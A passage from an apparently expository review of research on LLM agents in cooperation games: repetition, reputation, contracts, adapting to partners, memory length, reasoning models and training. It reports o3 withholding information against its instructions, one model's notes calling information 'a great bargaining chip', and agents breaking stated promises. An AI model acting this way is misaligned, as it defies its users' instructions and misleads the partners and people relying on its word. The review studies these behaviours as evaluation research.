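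Testing several paraphrases of each story shows how large a difference between stories must be before it can be attributed to the story rather than the wording. For example, an agent might cooperate 60% of the time when the story is about friends and 30% when it is about firms. If two paraphrases of the friends story give 45% and 75%, the 30-point gap between friends and firms could come from wording alone.

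Two further checks would catch simpler failures. Testers can ask the model what each player receives for each pair of moves, which would show whether it reads penalties as rewards. They can also count unreadable replies separately. Ye and colleagues recorded a reply as a defection if their program still could not read it after further attempts, so a prompt format that produced more such replies would make an agent look less cooperative. Han and colleagues did the same but limited these cases to 2% of decisions in each round of data collection.

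The same controls can work in games played through conversation. In the strike game, testers could keep every character and speech but cut the bonus from 2 to 0.5. Strikers give up a day's pay of 1, so they would then lose money even if the strike succeeded. Agents told only to earn as much as possible would be following the story rather than the payoffs if they still went on strike.

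## When the partners change

An agent can understand the payoffs however they are worded and still do badly because it misjudges the other player. In the Concordia Contest, MegaMind fell from first to last by Elo when rival agents replaced the organisers' background characters. Games between copies of one agent tend to hide this weakness because the copies share the same habits.

### The same strategy with a copy and with strangers

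Suppose three agents play six-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without knowing which round is the last. The first agent always cooperates. The second plays grim trigger, cooperating until its partner defects and then defecting for good. The third plays tit-for-tat. Each plays against a copy of itself, a cautious stranger that defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, and an exploiter that always defects.

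| Strategy | Total with its own copy | Total with the cautious stranger | Total with the exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 18 | 15 | 5 |

All three earn 18 with their copies, so testing them among copies doesn't distinguish them. The agent that always cooperates loses to the exploiter by 30 to 0. Grim trigger avoids most of that loss, but after the cautious stranger's single opening defection it defects in every later round, and both players finish with 9.

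Tit-for-tat matches the best score in every column, but it never restores cooperation with the stranger. The two players take turns exploiting each other and get 15 each. If tit-for-tat had not retaliated against the first defection, it would still have earned 15, and the stranger would have earned 20.

### Reading a partner

To do well with all three partners, an agent has to notice what its partner does, infer what type of player the partner is or what norm it follows, choose a reply, and repair cooperation after a breakdown.

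*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted small computer programs to the choices of people and language models. The programs for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 tracked more complex patterns in an opponent's moves than the program for people did. But none of the programs accounted for an opponent adapting to the player, and both people and models had limited success against opponents that adapted.

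Inferring a partner's type is harder when several types would behave alike. The small DeepSeek model that Das and Dube studied often mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection. It used about 31% of its reasoning to identify the strategy of easily recognised opponents, but only half that share when opponents were ambiguous. Late in those ambiguous games, about half of its reasoning consisted of repeating the history and reversing earlier conclusions. The model also expressed less confusion as the rounds passed, whether or not its belief was correct, so it seldom reconsidered a wrong one.

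*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that agents which update their beliefs about an opponent, and learn to respond well to that opponent, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game. This gives little assurance about a ten-round negotiation. Equilibrium play also need not be cooperative, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

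### CoopEval's four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the conditions around a game could make cooperation worthwhile. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) play four social dilemmas.

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2.
- In a public goods game, three players can each pay into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
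- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gains 2 more and the other player loses 2.
- In a trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The researchers combined each game with four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round after each round. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. Under mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise defect". Under contracts, players can agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

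A contract can remove the dilemma. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give them 2. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is the best reply to either move.

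Every model played every other model, and each combination ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the published average payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
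|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

With a good contract or mediator, players do not need to work out what a stranger will do, so the success of contracts and mediation is not evidence that the models adapt well to strangers. Each group also voted on which contract or mediator to use, so it needed only one good proposal.

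Cooperation was lower with changing partners than with a fixed one in all four dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation, like the other mechanisms, can support full cooperation in theory, so the low scores reflect how the models used it. Showing the models more of their partners' background lowered the scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler records, a greater chance of further rounds also reduced cooperation, although it should make a good reputation more valuable.

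The models had much less trouble with new partners in the Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. The average payoff was 4.96 out of 5 with changing partners and the simpler records, compared with 4.79 with a fixed partner. A hunter gains nothing by betraying a partner who hunts the stag, so changing partners seems to do the most damage when players are also tempted to exploit them.

Moving from repetition to reputation changes what the agent has to read and who can punish a defection, as well as the partner, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of changing partners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the reputation systems may have failed partly because they showed agents histories without giving them a shared norm for judging them. An agent with a defection on its record could have been exploiting others or punishing an exploiter. Tewolde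 therefore treats the results as a comparison of particular designs and expects that other reputation systems could rank differently.

### Ranking agents when both sides can gain

Tewolde and colleagues also ranked the models by deviation ratings, a method that Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed in *Deviation Ratings* for games that are not pure contests. The method treats each player as a user who chooses which agent to send into the game. It assigns a probability to each combination of agents so that no user could gain on average by always sending one particular agent instead. If several sets of probabilities qualify, it picks the set that makes the average gain from the best switch as low as possible. An agent's rating is the average gain from switching to it, which is always zero or negative.

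Suppose the only agents available for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma are one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The only stable outcome is for both users to send the defector and get 1 each. A user who switched to the cooperator would get 0, which is 1 less, so the cooperator's rating is −1 and the defector's is 0.

Unlike Elo ratings, deviation ratings stay the same when researchers add exact copies of an agent, and they use the size of payoffs instead of wins and losses.

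A high rating still doesn't show that an agent cooperates well. In the six-round game above, two tit-for-tat players get 18 points each and two exploiters get 6 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat gets 5 and the exploiter gets 10. The rating method gives the tit-for-tat pair a probability of 1/9 and the exploiter pair 8/9. A player who switches to either type then loses 8/9 of a point on average, so both types receive the same rating, even though two tit-for-tat players score three times as much as two exploiters.

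In CoopEval, one of the two Gemini configurations ranked first or joint first in four conditions: no mechanism, repetition, mediation and contracts. GPT-4o ranked last in all four. The researchers could not calculate deviation ratings for the reputation condition, where an agent's payoff depends on a changing series of partners instead of a fixed group. This is the condition that best tests how agents cope with new partners.

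### Partners whose best reply is known

In a game with scripted partners, researchers can calculate the best reply and compare it with what the agent does. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a collective-risk dilemma, a game originally designed to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability *p*.

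A player who contributes an equal share of the target pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above 1/2.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When playing with copies of themselves, all except Grok contributed about 20 each at every positive level of risk, and Grok usually contributed much more. All except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. When asked, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually identify the plan with the higher expected payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but they failed to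 apply this when choosing their contributions, which hardly changed.

In another 1,000 of the games, one model played with five scripted partners, who always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. The model made the best reply in 186 games, and in all of these the best reply was an equal share. In 700 games the only best reply was to contribute nothing, and no model did so.

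That count is too harsh. The agents did not know that their partners followed scripts, so an early contribution could have been a reasonable way to find out. The prompt also did not include the goal of maximising their own payoff. When the researchers added that goal to a more neutrally worded prompt in games between copies of the same model, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3.

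Contributions made after the outcome is settled are better evidence, because they help nobody. With partners who never contributed, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave at most 0.2 units per game after the target became unreachable, while Qwen gave 12.1 and Grok gave 11.1. Qwen and Grok may have miscounted, though, since the prompt did not show the running total.

Most of the models adjusted to their partners, though only roughly, so the title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is too strong for them. With partners who gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and the level of risk explained almost none.

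A rule that works among copies of one model can fail when a different model joins the group. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, nearly always by each giving exactly 2 in every round. When Qwen replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had not given extra to cover a shortfall.

### Repairing trust after a breakdown

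After ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player and a constant defector have identical records. An agent that remembers only those rounds must cooperate again to tell them apart. Suppose ten rounds remain and the agent cooperates in the first two as a test. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent gets 0 in the first round and can get 3 in each of the other nine by continuing to cooperate, for a total of 27, compared with 10 if it keeps defecting. If the partner always defects, the agent loses 2 points by testing. The test raises the agent's expected score if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above 2/19, or about 11%.

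In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a longer memory can make such repair less likely. They had copies of the same model play CoopEval's four types of dilemma for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. They tested seven open models, all much weaker than the current leading models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80.

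Liu and colleagues report this "memory curse" in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Their count includes some very small declines, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game. The effect also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time whenever they could see any history.

The researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation to test whether the record's length or its content caused the decline. Cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, so length alone was not the cause. A sensible agent should also trust a partner with a nearly perfect record more, so this result does not by itself show a fault in the models.

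When copies of Gemma-3-12B played the trust game with each other, their cooperation fell from 51.2% to 9.5% and their reward from 8.59 to 5.19 as their memory grew from two rounds to 80. Each copy's partner could have cooperated too, so the copies were not protecting themselves from an exploiter. In other matches, the researchers paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. When Llama-4-Scout played the trust game this way, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner.

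### Crowds of anonymous agents

In a large group, an agent may not know which of the others defected. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation by having models write complete strategies as computer programs. In each round, a program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 programs for three games, half from "selfish" instructions and half from "collective" ones.

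The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% and 11% |
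| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% and 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% and 19% |

Larger groups make it harder to reward or punish a particular partner, but they can also change the incentives. The public goods game doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.50 units in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. So the collapse in that game doesn't necessarily mean that the programs adapted worse to larger groups.

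CoopEval had the opposite result. It simulated a population moving towards the models that earned more, and the score under repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992. Its games had only two or three players, who could see what each of the others had done and respond to it. The higher score does not show that any agent learned to adapt, because the simulation only changed how common each model was.

Selection can also favour different models depending on who competes with whom. In a single collective-risk game, players who contribute less keep more than the others at their table. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within one group of six, it favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than its tablemates. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when the researchers chose models at random. When 30 agents mixed at tables of six,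 selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini, which contributed an equal share.

### When caution is the right reply

People also cooperate less with strangers, which may be sensible because defecting brings a higher payoff if future partners will not know about it. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, cite an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Gao and Raffo gave a similar game to five small open models. Two of them did not adapt to changing partners as people did: Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

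This defence applies less well to CoopEval's reputation games, in which future partners could see a defection and respond to it. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were, if anything, more generous when a third person could return their kindness than when only the recipient could. But that experiment tested whether people who had received help passed it on to others, which differs from judging a stranger by their record.

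An agent is also right to stop cooperating with an exploiter. In the six-round example, stopping after the first round raises its total from 0 to 5. But a prudent agent should treat partners with good records better than partners with bad ones. In CoopEval's reputation games, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, which could be prudence. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which is hard to explain as fear of exploiters. But partners lacked a record only in the first round, so the models may simply have become less cooperative as the game went on.

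### Telling prudence from failure to adapt

A single cooperation rate can't show whether an agent is careful or distrusts everybody. A test needs to pair the agent with several partners that call for different best replies, while keeping the rules and wording the same. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with enough rounds left, the following patterns would distinguish four kinds of agent.

| Agent | With a reciprocator | With an exploiter | After the exploiter begins to reciprocate |
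|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent | Cooperates | Stops cooperating | Tries again, then cooperates |
| Always trusting | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating |
| Always suspicious | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Unable to repair | Cooperates | Stops cooperating | Keeps defecting |

The prompt should state the agent's goal, since an agent that gives to an exploiter may have a goal that includes the exploiter's payoff. Testers should report the agent's earnings as a share of what the best reply would have earned. They should allow a few rounds for learning and not count a reasonable test of the partner as a mistake.

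Testers can find the step that failed by asking the agent what its partner did, what it expects the partner to do next, and which reply would earn the most. They ask in separate calls, and the answers don't enter the game. An agent that answers all three questions correctly but still makes the wrong move has failed to act on what it knows. An agent that expects a reciprocator to defect has misread its partner.

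Tests with changing partners also need to control for how much the agent has to read. Researchers should run the same reputation game twice, once with a new partner each round and once with the same partner throughout, and show the agent equally long records in both. Otherwise they cannot tell whether an agent struggled because its partners were new or because it had more to read.

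## Unable to cooperate or not inclined to

An agent can judge its partner correctly, identify the move that would help, and still not make it. Its score alone doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or the inclination.

Testers can try to tell whether an agent is unable to cooperate or not inclined to by seeing which changes to the test raise its score. An agent that scores higher when given step-by-step instructions probably lacked competence. If a small payment for helping raises the score, the agent probably lacked the inclination, since a payment doesn't teach it how to do the task.

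### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues applied this logic to a setting with no temptation to defect. Ten copies of a model work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. Between them, they start with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows which agent holds each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and nothing for helping.

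Every agent's prompt included instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate, so an agent that withheld information was not following them. A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted at once completed 204 tasks.

The researchers then had software handle one side of the exchange, either sending all the requests or answering them all. They also tested two changes to the normal game. One was a protocol telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The other was a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent. The first three columns of figures show output as a share of the 204 tasks, and the last two show the change from normal play.

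| Model | Normal play | Software requests | Software answers | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
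| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |

o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did almost perfectly when software answered their requests, but completed less than a fifth of the possible tasks when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues describe these models as limited by cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite pattern, which suggests that it was willing to help but bad at requesting what it needed.

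The protocol raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157, and the bonus raised o3's from 34 to 100. Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit protocols help models that lack competence, and small incentives help models that are not inclined to cooperate.

### Problems with the diagnosis

Only o3 clearly fits this conclusion. When software made the requests, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini also seemed limited by cooperation, but both gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the clearest case of limited competence, gained only 21% from the protocol.

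One reason may be that the protocol tells agents to send information as well as how to request it, so it could change the behaviour of both unwilling and confused agents. The bonus could also help a confused agent by drawing its attention to requests it had overlooked. Testers could separate these effects by giving the protocol's three steps one at a time, and by reminding agents to answer requests without offering them a bonus for it.

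When software made the requests, agents still had to submit their own tasks, so this condition did not isolate willingness to cooperate either. o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information, compared with 100% when software answered its requests. It could submit tasks, but may have lost track of them while handling so many requests. It also answered only 62% of the requests. If each of the four pieces for a task has a 62% chance of arriving, all four arrive only 15% of the time, so even partial withholding can greatly reduce a group's output.

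o3-mini's result is harder to explain by unwillingness. It completed about 103 tasks in normal play and 35 when software made the requests, although an unwilling agent has no obvious reason to do worse when requests arrive more reliably.

About 39% of o3's private notes contained explicit talk of withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one o3 described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". The figure was 8% for GPT-5-mini, 0.1% for o3-mini, and zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yadav and colleagues say the notes confirm that the models limited by cooperation withheld information deliberately. That is plausible for o3, but o3-mini's notes provide almost no evidence of it.

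*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found no clear relationship between general capability and output across its eight models (correlation = 0.16, *p* = 0.71).

### Reasoning models that stopped contributing

The stronger evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation comes from 2025 studies of models trained to reason at length before answering.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which grew by 60% before its members shared it equally. If all seven agents joined the same pool, each got back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributed. But each ended the round with 32 tokens if they all contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed.

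Each round, agents also chose between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members received another 20 tokens that they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
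|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less on average than the others, but only the two o1 models free-rode in most of their decisions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini tended to contribute a fixed amount of about 10 tokens. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title would suggest. But the high-effort average comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's. The models also differed in training, so the table does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

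*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by adding reasoning steps to one model. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it worked through 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one published list ended with the instruction to "ensure self-interest", so such steps can give the model a selfish goal as well as more time to think.

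Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same developers, testing each in 100 single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and o1 16 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times and its "Thinking" version 3 times. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times without extended thinking and 96 times with it.

In repeated games, o1 did better than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups made up only of o1 did badly. Four copies of o1 earned an average of 740 points over ten rounds, compared with 3,932 for four copies of GPT-4o.

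### Does the link hold in 2026?

Stronger reasoning does not generally mean less cooperation in the newer models. The paired Claude and Gemini models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cooperated about as often with extended reasoning as without it, and the larger Claude models cooperated most of the time.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested two generations of models with scripted partners in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Among the newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, GPT-5.2 54% and Gemini 3 52%. The older Claude 3.5 cooperated 57% of the time and GPT-4o 43%.

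These averages don't show how much the newer models' behaviour depended on their partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but 18% of the time with extortionate partners, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating.

The study also included a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Because defecting has no selfish advantage, this game tests understanding better than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some of the older models' defections in other games may therefore have come from confusion.

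All three newer models seemed to understand the payoffs, so their different behavior in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like a difference in inclination rather than ability. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when pictures of the partner's face suggested a cooperative attitude.

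The comparison between generations has the same weakness as the 2025 studies, because the newer models differ in size and training as well as reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every decision, whereas the older ones did so only in separate runs. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so at least part of the improvement probably came from training.

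Most of these results could be explained by reasoning, if it makes a model better at choosing whatever earns it the most. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, that means defecting, but with a generous partner and many rounds left, it can mean cooperating. This doesn't explain why Claude cooperated in the final round, so a model's inclinations must also matter.

### What agents do, think and say

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to observe inclinations more directly. They tested 11 language models and 50 people on 24 games, from the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf. On each turn, a model gave an action, a short explanation and, if the game allowed conversation, a message to the other players. Fixed formulas scored the actions from 0 to 100, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the explanations and messages.

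The models that reasoned most scored high on their explanations but low on their messages. The gap was largest in games with hidden information.

| Player, in games with hidden information | Actions | Explanations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 82 | 92 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 82 | 90 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78 | 94 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| People | 81 | 78 | 85 |

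Xie and colleagues conclude that people are much more consistent than models across what they do, think and say. The reasoning models' scores support this, but Claude Opus 4.5's average scores for the three are closer together than people's. Similar scores are also weak evidence of consistency, because a player could write excellent messages and choose good actions while regularly breaking its promises.

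Reading a model's explanations and messages over a whole game can reveal more than its actions alone. Kimi-K2-Thinking played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.1, and both knew which round was the last. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds, so a tester who looked only at its actions would have had no warning before it defected in the tenth. But its explanations became more self-interested. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge rated their self-interest at 34 in the first three rounds, 63 in the next six and 94 in the last. Kimi's messages remained friendly but became less committed.

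### Why stated reasons are weak evidence of motives

A model's explanation may not describe how it made its choice. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure the quality of stated reasoning, not the model's hidden computation. Their required format also puts the action before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the action unless the model reasoned before answering. The sample format in Yadav and colleagues' prompt has the same order, although agents could read their earlier notes in later rounds.

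The prompt can also determine which motives a model mentions. Xie and colleagues asked models to explain why their action maximised their expected total payoff. Early in a repeated game, a natural answer is that cooperating keeps the partner cooperating. That answer no longer applies in the last round, so even a model whose goal had not changed would sound more selfish. Kimi's explanations may therefore reflect a fixed goal in changing circumstances rather than the "motive drift" that the researchers describe.

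The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, is another possible source of error, especially because it was also one of the players. Xie and colleagues found that its ratings agreed strongly with those of three people on 200 games, and their main findings held with a different judge. These checks give more reason to trust the ratings, but people who read the same explanation as the judge can be misled in the same way.

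Broken promises are easier to verify because testers only need to compare an agent's words with its later actions. In another published example, an agent wrote in round 9 that it would keep cooperating to the end, then defected in round 10. It broke its promise whether it had planned to deceive its partner or had changed its mind.

### When defecting is obedience

M3-Bench instructed each model to maximise its own total payoff but rewarded cooperation in its scoring, so it penalised models for following their instructions. For the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the action score averages four measures: the player's cooperation, whether it avoided exploiting a cooperator, its payoff and whether both players cooperated. A model that defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff in the game but zero on the other three measures, so its score cannot exceed 25 out of 100. A model that cooperates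 with a cooperator scores at least 75.

The same objection applies to any test that tells agents to maximise their own points in a single-round dilemma and then counts defection as a failure. CoopEval found near-total defection in single-round games, which is how competent agents with that goal would play.

The objection does not apply to every defection. o3 withheld information even though it was prompted to maximise the group's revenue. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat early in a long game usually lowers its own total, so its choice is poor even by a selfish standard. An instruction to maximise points also leaves open whether the agent may lie, and a user might object to a broken promise even if breaking it earned more points.

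If the prompt gives no goal, as in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, the model has to supply one. Its behaviour shows what it tends to do by default, so a low contribution is not necessarily a mistake. Claude's sharp drop in contributions in Huynh and colleagues' climate game suggests that a stated goal can change that behaviour greatly.

### How to set the instructions

Testers can separate ability, obedience and default inclination by giving an agent different goals in the same game. They could use the following versions of the usual one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

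| Goal in the prompt | Best move | What defection suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own points | Defect | The agent followed the goal |
| Maximise both players' combined points | Cooperate | The agent misunderstood the game or did not follow the goal |
| No goal | Depends on what the agent values | The agent is not inclined to cooperate by default, if it understands the game |

An agent with the combined goal doesn't need to predict its partner's move, because cooperating raises the total either way: from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. If the agent still defects, asking it for these totals would help show whether it misunderstood the game or was not inclined to pursue the goal.

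Testers should score agents on the goal set in the prompt. If that goal is to maximise the agents' own points, testers should rank them by those points and report cooperation separately. The prompt should also state whether the game will continue, whether the partner has the same goal and whether promises are binding. To measure how inclined agents are to cooperate by default, testers should leave out encouragement such as "cooperate with the other agents". Yadav and colleagues included it because they were testing whether models followed an instruction to cooperate.

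Testers should ask for explanations in neutral terms, such as "explain your choice". They should also run some games without asking, since asking a model to explain itself can change what it does.

A company choosing an agent to negotiate for it should test the agent with the instructions it will have in real negotiations. An agent told to get the lowest price and keep every promise performs well if it bargains hard, but fails if it promises a repeat order to win a discount and then cancels the order.

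## Whether training produces social skill that transfers

An instruction to cooperate works only while it is in the prompt. Training changes the model itself, so it might produce an agent that copes with new games and partners without being told how. Most experiments fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on a narrower task. Many use reinforcement learning, the method used to train the original Melting Pot agents.

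### Why learning from one's own reward leads to defection

Suppose two agents play a single round of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), and each cooperates half the time. Each earns 2.25 on average. If one of them starts cooperating 60% of the time, it loses 0.15 and its partner gains 0.35. Training that rewards each agent only for its own payoff therefore pushes both to cooperate less, even though each would gain 0.19 if both cooperated 60% of the time. If an agent's partner cooperates with probability *y*, raising the agent's own probability of cooperating by *d* lowers its average payoff by *d*(1 + *y*). This loss is positive for every *y*, so learning stops only when neither agent cooperates.

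When a game is repeated, cooperation can be the best reply to a partner that reciprocates. But early in training the partner usually doesn't reciprocate reliably, so defecting still earns more. Ordinary training methods also treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. They credit an agent with the points it gains by defecting but don't account for the partner learning to defect in response.

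Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, doesn't remove the problem, because each update still treats the copy's moves as fixed. It can also produce an agent that does well against the latest version of itself but badly against other opponents.

### Rewarding reciprocity

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) showed that language models have the same problem. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

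- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B and the game's name removed.
- Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values.
- Trust-and-Split, in which players divide ten coins. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

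In Trust-and-Split, the two players earn the most together when all ten coins go to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0, but each has the higher value about half the time, so both average about 50 a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, and they average 27.5 a round.

With ordinary training, every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

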